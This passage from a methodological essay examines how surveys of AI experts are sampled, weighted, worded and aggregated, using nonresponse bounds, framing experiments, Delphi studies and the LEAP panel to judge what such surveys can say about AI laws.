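The participants explained this divide in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. Others pointed out that believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The interviews don't establish which explanation is true. If company staff have seen better evidence, an analyst should give their views extra weight on this question. If believers seek out those jobs, or the companies encourage exaggeration, their agreement with one another is weaker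 evidence.

The 25 also disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses them. Participants made three main objections:

- A limit precise enough to measure, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger.
- Checking that everyone complies would be very difficult.
- A limit that comes too early blocks useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

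Field and colleagues report that almost all of their 25 participants favoured measures based on transparency, but only five clearly preferred these to fixed limits. The researchers recruited ten of the participants through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, although they did ask for people who might disagree. The researchers make no claim about consensus. Their interviews help explain why experts might reject a red line, but a larger survey would be needed to estimate how many do.

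In recent surveys, the most concerned group is people who work on existential risk. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in that work, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years, the median was 5 percent. The gap is large, although the summit's question was not limited to AI.

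When the organisers published the results online, readers objected to how they had chosen the group. One argued that the organisers had invited people who shared a set of beliefs, asked them to read memos in favour of those beliefs, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of leaders in the field. He guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another reader listed five schools of thought outside that set of beliefs, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and someone who had attended thought about half of them were decently represented. This reader worried less about who was invited than that the meeting was too large for everyone there to count as a leader. A third noted that people who think AGI is far off rarely become leaders in AI safety, and that those who worry about AI's present harms would not come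 to such a summit.

The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and they had already warned that the group was self-selected. Its members also disagreed, with estimates ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The survey is a reasonable guide to what attendees at this summit believe, but anyone who quotes it as the view of "AI experts" makes a claim about a much larger group that the organisers never tried to sample.

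### How weights can decide the majority

Suppose an analyst asks three groups about a licensing law, and 80 percent of safety researchers, 50 percent of conference authors and 30 percent of company staff support it. To get one figure, the analyst multiplies each group's support by a weight and adds the results. The weights must sum to 1.

With equal weights, support is (80 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 53 percent. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 16 + 15 + 15 = 46 percent, so changing the weights is enough to remove the majority.

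If the safety researchers have weight *w* and the other two groups share the rest equally, overall support is 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*), which is above 50 percent only if *w* is more than one quarter. Whether experts support licensing therefore depends on whether safety researchers should get more than a quarter of the weight.

Researchers who add up all the answers are also weighting them, because each group counts in proportion to how many of its members replied. Smith et al. surveyed 250 people who use AI at work, 94 who build it and 56 policymakers, so the users would have about 62 percent of the weight in a combined figure. Group size also affects the results in Field's data. The average score for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13 across all respondents, which indicates slight agreement, but it falls to 2.80, or slight disagreement, if his three main groups count equally.

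There are several reasonable ways to weight the groups. Weighting them by size treats every expert alike, but conference authors are so numerous that the few hundred people who study AI regulation would hardly affect the result. Weighting every group equally avoids this, but it gives power to whoever draws the boundaries, since splitting a group in two doubles its weight relative to the others. Weighting by relevant knowledge makes the most sense in principle, but someone has to judge what is relevant, and the weights would have to change with each proposition. For example, the opinions of company staff might count for a lot on whether a deadline is feasible but for little on whether the law should exist.

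An analyst could instead ask each group only about the part of the problem it knows best. Safety researchers would estimate how much a law reduces the risk, and economists would estimate its cost. This uses their knowledge well, but the analyst then has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost. The conclusion would be the analyst's own policy judgement, and it would be wrong to present it as the experts'.

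### People who do not answer

Nonresponse biases a survey's result if the invited people who don't answer think differently from those who do. The nonrespondents' views are unknown, but an analyst can calculate the highest and lowest results the survey could have produced if everyone had answered.

Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, and *a* the share of respondents who agree with a proposition. If everyone who didn't respond disagrees, agreement among all those invited is *r* × *a*. If all the nonrespondents agree, it is *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, so inviting more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share responds.

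In the GovAI survey, 50 of 51 respondents agreed with each of the most popular practices, but Schuett and colleagues had invited 92 people. Agreement among all 92 could be anywhere from 54 percent (50/92) to 99 percent (91/92), depending on what the 41 who did not respond think. Even the lowest figure is a majority, but a two-thirds consensus would need at least 12 of the 41 to agree as well. That seems likely, though not certain, for something as uncontroversial as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

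Large surveys can do much worse by this measure. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues believe is the largest such survey ever (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The response rate was 4 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If 60 percent of respondents held some view, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 2 to 98 percent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, also invited authors from leading conferences, and only 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part.

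| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | 55% | 45 points |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 85 points |
| Field | 111 | 10% | 90 points |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 582 | 6% | 94 points |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 | 4% | 96 points |

The smallest survey has the narrowest bounds and the largest has the widest. A large sample does nothing about the people who stayed silent.

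The bounds assume that nonrespondents would all have given the same answer, so the true share is probably far from either bound. It is often more useful to ask how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a majority. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which puts the share among all those invited between 11 and 95 percent. For there to be no majority, support among nonrespondents would have to be below about 46 percent, 24 points lower than among respondents. Whether a difference that large is plausible depends on why people didn't respond.

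AI Impacts tried to reduce and measure the bias caused by some people not answering its survey. Its invitations described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to take part. It offered $50 to one small test group and nothing to another, found that far more people replied when offered money, and then offered it to everyone. It also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited.

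The citation figure is consistent with the suspicion of Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, that surveys like this attract junior people with less email to answer. Any such skew may not have affected the forecasts much, since Grace and colleagues found no significant link between a person's citations and when they expected machines to outperform people at every task.

AI Impacts also checked whether people worried about AI had inflated the risk estimates. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5 percent. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. This is good evidence that the 5 percent figure did not come from people who were already worried about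 AI.

It is weaker evidence about policy. An industry researcher has more to lose from a licensing law than from a forecast, and industry researchers were the most under-represented group the researchers compared. Some people also refuse to take part on principle. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to its 2024 survey for their reasons, only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

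A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each of them more, perhaps $100. This looks like a better use of the money. If half of them replied, the gap between the bounds would shrink from 85 points to 50, and 2,000 answers would still keep random error to about two points either way. The $100 might not persuade half of them, so it would be worth testing the payment on a few hundred people first.

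### What to decide beforehand and what to publish

An analyst should publish the rule that defines the frame and the number of people left at each stage. Grace and colleagues report that they collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, so readers can calculate the bounds themselves. AI Impacts complains that outsiders cannot check how O'Donovan and colleagues chose the people they surveyed. AI Impacts has an interest in making this criticism because it runs a rival survey, but a published rule would settle whether the criticism is right.

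Results for each group, with the number of people in it, should come before any combined figure. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 29 European experts answered two rounds of questions on AI governance. The study lists its respondents by type and round and warns that few came from industry. Readers can see that eight academics took part in the first round and six in the second, so they are less likely to mistake these academics' views for those of European academics in general.

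If the analyst also wants a combined figure, they should publish the weights before collecting any answers, and report with the result the weight at which the majority would flip. In the licensing example, readers could then see which side has the majority under their own weighting, whether they would give safety researchers a third of the say or a fifth.

Respondents should state their employer, any shares in AI companies, their main source of research funding and, for lawyers and consultants, any clients with a stake in the law. The analyst can then report the results with and without the people who stand to gain or lose. In a small group these details could identify someone, so broad categories such as "employed by a frontier developer" are safer than company names.

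The report should also name the survey's funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace and colleagues' survey. AI Impacts has responded to the suspicion that it might have shaped the survey to please them, saying that this kind of work is easy to fund and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The answer is reasonable, though it comes from the people under suspicion. It is more convincing because they also published their questions and anonymised data, so someone with different funders can check the analysis.

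## Writing questions that can be compared with a law

Asking even well-chosen experts whether "AI should be regulated" reveals very little about whether a law reflects their views, because someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who only wants companies to publish a safety plan would both agree. A useful question describes a duty in enough detail that a reader can check whether the statute contains it.

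### From a slogan to a provision

For this purpose, a legal duty has five parts: who must obey it, above what threshold it applies, what they must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't. The table adds these parts to the slogan one at a time. The size of the fine is invented.

| Part added | New wording | What the analyst can now check |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI should be regulated. | Almost nothing, since nearly any law on AI would match |
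| Who must obey | The law should regulate companies that train AI models. | A law that binds only the hospitals and banks that use AI does not match |
| Threshold | It should apply to those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. | New York's threshold matches; the EU's, at 10²⁵, takes in more models |
| Duty | Each year they should undergo an audit of whether they followed their published safety plan. | A law that only makes companies publish a plan falls short |
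| Who checks | The auditor should be independent of the company and hold a state licence. | A law that lets companies audit themselves falls short |
| Consequence | A company that misses an audit should pay a fine of up to $10 million. | A law with the same duty and no penalty falls short |

The finished item can be checked against a statute, but an expert who rejects it may object to only one part, perhaps because $10 million is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The analyst should therefore turn each part into its own question with several possible answers. For the question about the auditor, the answers could be the company's own staff, a firm the company chooses, a firm with a state licence, or a government agency. The expert then sees their chosen answers combined into one provision and says whether they would prefer it to having no such law. This last question matters because people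 may like each part but dislike the combination.

Key words need definitions too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of American voters polled agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The pollsters did not specify a mechanism. They explain that researchers apply the idea to controls on specialised computing hardware, cutting off customers' access to a model, and shutting down the power or network in a data centre. A legislator could cite the 86 percent in support of a law requiring any of these, though the voters may have had only one in mind, or no particular mechanism at all.

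### Facts, goals and measures

An expert may oppose yearly audits because she doubts that they would lower the risk or because she thinks they would cost too much. To find out which, an analyst can ask about the facts, the goal and the measure separately:

- **Facts:** How likely is it that a frontier model will contribute to an attack or accident that kills more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, if the law does not require audits? How likely is it if the law does?
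- **Goal:** How long a delay to new models would you accept to lower that probability by one percentage point?
- **Measure:** Should the law require the audits?

The first pair of answers gives *p* and *q* from the earlier inequality, and the second shows how the expert weighs harm against cost. Only the third is a policy judgement to compare with the law. The others show what might change that judgement. Better evidence about audits could persuade an expert who doubts that they work, while one who objects to the delay would need a faster audit. If someone expects audits to help a great deal, accepts the delay and still opposes them, the analyst may have missed a reason, such as a doubt about whether a court would uphold the law. A comment box would help the analyst find such reasons.

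A single question about "concern" combines likelihood and severity. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the answers whether a researcher thought a scenario was especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers, because someone who has just estimated the chance of a mass-casualty attack may view audits more favorably. Half the experts could answer the policy question first.

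### How far wording moves expert answers

Framing effects influence AI experts too. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could outperform human workers at every task, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

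A legislator could use either date. If a law's duties began in 2050, they would probably come too late under the first forecast and decades early under the second.

The 69-year gap may not be entirely a framing effect. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Picturing a particular surgeon or plumber may make full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

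The same survey included a cleaner test, which randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Both groups were judging the same event, so the format itself probably doubled the estimate.

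Lay people can be far more sensitive to how a question is framed. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times apart, depending on whether the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from shifts this large.

These experiments all concern forecasts, so they do not show that wording would change experts' views on a licensing law as much. Wording also does not always matter, as the extra example in the question on safety research showed. An analyst therefore has to test the wording of each important item.

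### Two results on extinction

Different questions can produce results that only seem to contradict each other. Grace and colleagues worded their question about extinction or similar disempowerment in three ways, and the share of respondents who put the probability above 10 percent ranged from 41 to 51 percent.

In University College London's survey, researchers instead described in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 percent of 3,718 responses mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

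Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher might put the probability of extinction at 12 percent, be almost certain that AI will spread false information, and name misinformation when asked what worries her most. She would count among the 41 to 51 percent in the first survey but not the 3.4 percent in the second. The open question measures which worry comes to mind first, so it can miss other serious concerns.

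Misinformation shows the same drop. When Grace and colleagues put it on a list, 86 percent of researchers said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, about ten times the share who mentioned it in response to London's open question. The smaller figure doesn't mean that researchers are unconcerned about misinformation. The surveys also reached different people, but the change in format alone could explain most of a drop like this.

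The ranking of a concern in an open question also depends partly on how finely the coder divides it. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, put worries about aligning and controlling AI in a separate category from existential risk, and that category received 4.0 percent. The percentages for all the categories add up to well over 100, so some responses must have received more than one label. Combining alignment and control with existential risk would give between 4.0 and 7.4 percent, depending on the overlap. At 7.4 percent, the combined category would be the fourth most common worry, ahead of jobs.

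A legislator can't work out what to do from either survey result. Of the London responses, 4.0 percent mentioned regulation, but that category includes both people who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much. An open question is more useful before the main survey, when the answers can reveal measures or objections that the analyst would otherwise leave off the list.

### When the options leave something out

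The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts about the future of AI. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

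In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey had no option for someone who expected AI to stagnate or improve only modestly. Respondents might also treat the slow scenario as a natural minimum and raise their expectations to fit it.

Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers, replied that respondents were asked to choose the scenario that would best match reality, so the slow one also covered anything slower. He said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions allowed for less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, saw no sign of a strong framing effect in the answers, though he agreed that an option below all three scenarios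 might have improved the question. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can detect a framing effect from one version of a question. For the same reason, the objection identifies a possible bias but doesn't show that it occurred.

Murphy's defence is reasonable for a forecast but would not work for a policy question. If the mildest option is a yearly audit, an expert who wants no new law will have to choose the audit, and the analyst will count an opponent as a supporter. The options should range from no duty to a duty stricter than any in the laws being compared.

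The LEAP question had a second problem. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute initially reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability experts gave that scenario. Bouchard questioned this, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, shows why the two numbers differ.

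Let *r* be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it does not. Her average expectation is then

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

With invented values of *r* = 20 percent, *a* = 90 percent and *b* = 15 percent, this comes to 18 + 12 = 30 percent. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance should therefore answer 30 percent, because she expects some colleagues to choose "rapid" even if progress is slower. This assumes that the institute scores answers by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 15 percent, the more likely of the two outcomes.

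Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one respondent, the forecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Others may have done the same, so the 23 percent probably mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself because they wanted an answer they could score in 2030, and because they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. They said the error had little effect on their main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. He suggested asking experts directly for their own probabilities and adding a separate question about the panel that the institute could score.

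The argument about scoring does not apply to policy judgements, because no event in 2030 will show whether an expert was right to want an audit. To find out what experts prefer, an analyst should ask each of them for their own preference. If the analyst also asks what other experts would say, those answers should go in a separate column.

### Measures with no price attached

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Experts may do this because they are in a hurry, or because they feel they need a reason to disagree with a sensible-sounding statement. A list of safety measures makes the bias worse, since hardly anyone wants to be against safety. The GovAI experts' near-unanimous approval of their list may therefore overstate their support, though this does not mean that most of them opposed anything on it.

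An analyst can estimate this bias by giving a random half of the experts a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share *y* of the experts agree with anything, and a share *t* of the rest support the measure. If everyone agrees or disagrees, agreement with the two statements will be

*A* = *y* + (1 − *y*)*t* and *B* = *y* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *t*).

Adding these gives *A* + *B* = 1 + *y*. If 85 percent of one half agree that the law should require audits, and 30 percent of the other half agree that it should not, then *y* is 15 percent. Support among the remaining experts is (85 − 15) / 85, or about 82 percent. In this invented case, the bias makes little difference to the result, but it would matter much more if *A* were just above the threshold for consensus.

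Leaving a law's burden out of a survey question is a different problem, and it affects careful and careless respondents alike. Each expert then has to imagine the burden. A company employee may picture a week of paperwork and an economist a six-month delay, so the two are judging different laws.

The item should state the cost, for example "The audit would cost each company about $10 million a year and delay new models by a month." If nobody knows the true cost, the analyst can randomly show each expert a figure of $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. Suppose support is 80 percent at $1 million, 74 percent at $10 million and 41 percent at $100 million. The analyst can then report that a majority supports the audit at $10 million but not at $100 million. This is more informative than a single percentage, and it remains useful when better estimates of the cost arrive. The item should also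 state what the audit is meant to prevent, since giving only the cost would bias answers against it.

### Making experts choose

A forced choice, in which respondents must pick one of two or more options, can also bring out priorities. The voter poll mentioned earlier used this design, which is worth using in expert surveys too. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that describes its work as independent research and polling, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The results don't measure expert opinion, and they may not represent all voters well because the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

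| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A claim that people prefer a policy is incomplete without the alternative they rejected. A campaigner could truthfully say that 63 percent of these voters chose a ban lasting until research proves the systems safe, but only 21 percent chose it when they could have standards instead.

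The poll's questions on local data centres show this more clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. The share fell to 38 percent when the alternative included both safety rules and job protections such as worker retraining, so the poll cannot show how much of the 19-point drop was due to the safety rules.

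Two of the other choices isolate parts of a legal duty. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. Either result is easier to compare with a statute than the finding that 86 percent wanted an off switch.

The AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with their strongest objections, but a sponsor can still influence the result by choosing the opposing option. Its standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the no-regulation option held users responsible for illegal activity. A defender of light regulation might have compared the standards with existing liability law or voluntary testing instead. The institute also reports that support for oversight holds up across eight wordings, ranging from 59 to 78 percent. But the wordings described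 different policies, such as national-security testing and a review like the one for new drugs, so they are a weak test of whether wording matters.

Analysts could give experts harder choices than these. For example, they might say that a regulator has the staff to enforce only three of ten measures and ask which three it should enforce. Uuk and colleagues were more generous, letting their experts pick ten of 27 measures. To reduce the sponsor's influence, supporters and opponents of the law could each write the option they favour, and both could check the final wording before anyone answers the question.

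### Rejection, uncertainty and random wording

A survey should include some measures that the analyst expects most experts to reject, such as requiring a government licence for every AI model, however small. If 70 percent approve of both that and audits, their answers are weaker evidence that they support audits. The measures should be serious proposals, because an absurd one detects only respondents who aren't reading the questions. It also helps to record the expected rejections beforehand, since experts who support one of these measures may disagree with the analyst rather than approve of everything.

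Experts also need a "don't know" option, separate from "neither agree nor disagree". A lawyer may have no idea whether 10²⁶ operations is a sensible threshold, and if she has to guess, her guess will count as expert opinion. In the voter poll, "not sure" rose from 13 percent when voters chose between standards and a ban to 20 percent when they chose between a ban and no regulation. Some of those additional voters probably wanted something that wasn't on the list, so "none of these" should also be a separate option.

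The analyst must then decide whether to count "don't know" answers in the total. If 50 experts agree, 20 disagree and 30 do not know, agreement is 50 percent of everyone and 71 percent of those with a view. Only the second figure meets a two-thirds threshold, so the analyst has to decide in advance which figure the rule uses.

Finally, the analyst can write two or more fair versions of each important item and assign them to respondents at random. One might begin with the danger and the other with the cost, as long as both give the same information and describe the same duty. If support is 72 percent in one version and 55 in the other, the report should give both figures. With 100 experts per version and support near half, however, chance alone can produce a difference of about 14 points, compared with about 4 points for 1,000 per version. A survey of 50 specialists can therefore miss a large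 framing effect, and it would be better to interview a few of them first and ask each to explain in their own words what the law in the question would require.

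## Collecting opinions and deciding whether the experts agree

After writing the questions, an analyst has to decide how many times to ask them and whether the experts should see one another's answers. Researchers use four procedures. In a one-off survey, each expert answers once and alone. In a Delphi study, experts answer again after reading the group's anonymous answers and reasons. In a repeated panel, the same people answer questions at regular intervals. In a negotiated report, the contributors argue over a text until all of them can accept it.

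| Procedure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | How opinion was distributed among respondents at one time | Whether they would change their minds after hearing objections |
| Delphi study | Which disagreements survive an exchange of reasons | What the people who dropped out would have said |
| Repeated panel | Whether the same people change their minds and, for forecasts, how accurate they were | Whether a policy preference was right, since no later event settles it |
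| Negotiated report | A wording that every author can accept | How many authors would have preferred something stronger or weaker |

### One-off surveys and open letters

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned their national security practitioners only once, in confidence. One question was how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters at both extremes. The median is therefore a poor summary of their views.

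The survey shows that the practitioners gave different answers, but not why. One respondent may have pictured an agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon, while another pictured an AI that nobody can ever shut down. They could agree on every fact and still answer 75 and 15 percent. The researchers would have to go back to the respondents to find out whether they really disagreed or had understood the question differently.

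An open letter reveals even less, because it records only the people who agree. If *S* of the *N* people who could have signed a letter did so, support among them is between *S*/*N* and 100 percent. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the 2026 letter about pacing AI development. If 20,000 employees could have signed it (an invented number), support was between 5 and 100 percent. Someone who didn't sign may oppose the letter, object to a single sentence, fear for her job, or never have seen it. Another 1,000 employees could sign a letter demanding the opposite, and the two letters still wouldn't show which side was larger.

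Some experts will give an opinion only if their names stay private. In GovAI's *New Survey*, 33 of the 51 respondents allowed the institute to name them. A public letter might have missed the other 18.

A letter signed by employees shows that some of them share its concerns, which is useful if a company claims that none of its staff are worried. To measure consensus, an analyst could send the same text to a random sample of employees and ask whether they agree with it.

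### A Delphi study of European AI governance

A standard Delphi study starts with a questionnaire that asks for ratings and reasons. The organisers summarise the answers without names and send the summary to the experts, who can then revise their ratings. This repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is complete. Because the experts don't know who said what, they can change their minds without embarrassment and have less reason to defer to a famous colleague.

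In *Governing rapid technological change*, Atte Ojanen and three colleagues used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out the range of views on a policy without requiring the experts to agree. They emailed 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered 18 questions in the first round, from 16 April to 7 May 2024, and 19 people answered 12 questions in the second, from 28 May to 18 June.

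Of the 22 people who took part in the first round, 12 returned for the second, and seven newcomers joined them, for a total of 29 participants across both rounds. Ojanen and colleagues report a return rate of 63 percent, but this is the share of second-round respondents who had also answered the first round. The share of first-round respondents who came back was 55 percent. The researchers noticed no systematic difference between newcomers and returners, but with groups of seven and 12 they could have detected only a very large one.

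In the first round, respondents rated eight statements about the future for probability and desirability on five-point scales. The second round focused on policy options. The researchers mentioned general findings from the first round but did not show the panel its full results or ask anyone to revise an answer, because they had collected a great deal of text and the people who joined in the second round had no earlier answers to revise. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi, and it can't show whether discussion would have brought these experts closer together.

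To measure agreement, the researchers added up the answers at the neighbouring points on the scale where answers were most concentrated. A total above 80 percent counted as high consensus, above 70 percent as medium and above 60 percent as low. By this rule, the respondents reached high consensus, at 82 percent, on how likely safety concerns were to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years. But half of that 82 percent had chosen the neutral midpoint, and only ten of the 22 respondents called the restrictions unlikely or very unlikely.

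The rule works better for industry self-regulation, because the two responses it combines are both forms of disagreement. Eighty percent disagreed or strongly disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on self-regulation. But with about 20 answers, each person accounts for five percentage points, so the result would have fallen to medium consensus if one fewer person had disagreed. Only one person from industry took part in that round.

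The study's best-known result is a "desirability-probability gap." The table gives average ratings for the six statements that respondents on the whole found desirable, on a scale where 5 means very desirable or very likely.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
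| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger, more capable models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The experts thought the two most desirable outcomes were less likely than the three ranked next in desirability. This partly supports the claim that they considered the policies they most wanted among the least feasible. However, they gave the lowest probability to restrictions on larger models, which were also the least desired of the six outcomes. They also rated likelihood rather than feasibility, and a government may be able to set up citizens' panels but not want to.

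Respondents gave global governance middling ratings for probability, but 86 percent called it desirable or very desirable. If the researchers had asked only about probability, an analyst comparing expert opinion with a law might have mistaken those ratings for lukewarm support.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, experts read their peers' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers counted an item as consensus if 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale.

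The experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81 percent of items where the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule doesn't explain this pattern, because it is stricter at the end of the scale, where only ratings of 4 and 5 can count, than in the middle, where 2, 3 and 4 all do.

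For most risks, these experts gave governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for acting. They agreed far less about what to tackle first. When each chose three top concerns, only 27 percent included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. A legislator could cite Saeri and colleagues as evidence that experts want governments to act, but not as evidence for a particular law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the panel's ratings of vulnerable sectors with US federal documents.

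### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that it has 339 expert members, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The researchers sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Each month, panellists make forecasts and explain their reasoning.

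Many of the questions ask for a range as well as a best guess, which lets the researchers separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. For example, a quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30 percent. An average would hide this disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

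A panel can also show who has changed their mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (20 April to 11 May 2026), which repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15 percent of participants went up by more than one level and 11 percent went down by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the change in the average.

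The institute can also check how well its experts understand the pace of AI by comparing their forecasts with what happens. In the eighth wave, it asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the expected gain had already occurred.

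The panel had also been too cautious about mathematics, which makes it less likely that the METR result was a fluke of when METR published its tests. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the harder fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

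An underestimate like this can distort advice on policy. An expert who thinks dangerous systems are ten years away may be content with audits that start in 2028, but might want them sooner if she expected such systems in two years. The analyst can't correct her policy judgement by adjusting her forecast, because she may have other reasons for preferring 2028. A better method is to show her how the forecasts turned out and then ask about the audits again.

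### Reports that experts negotiate

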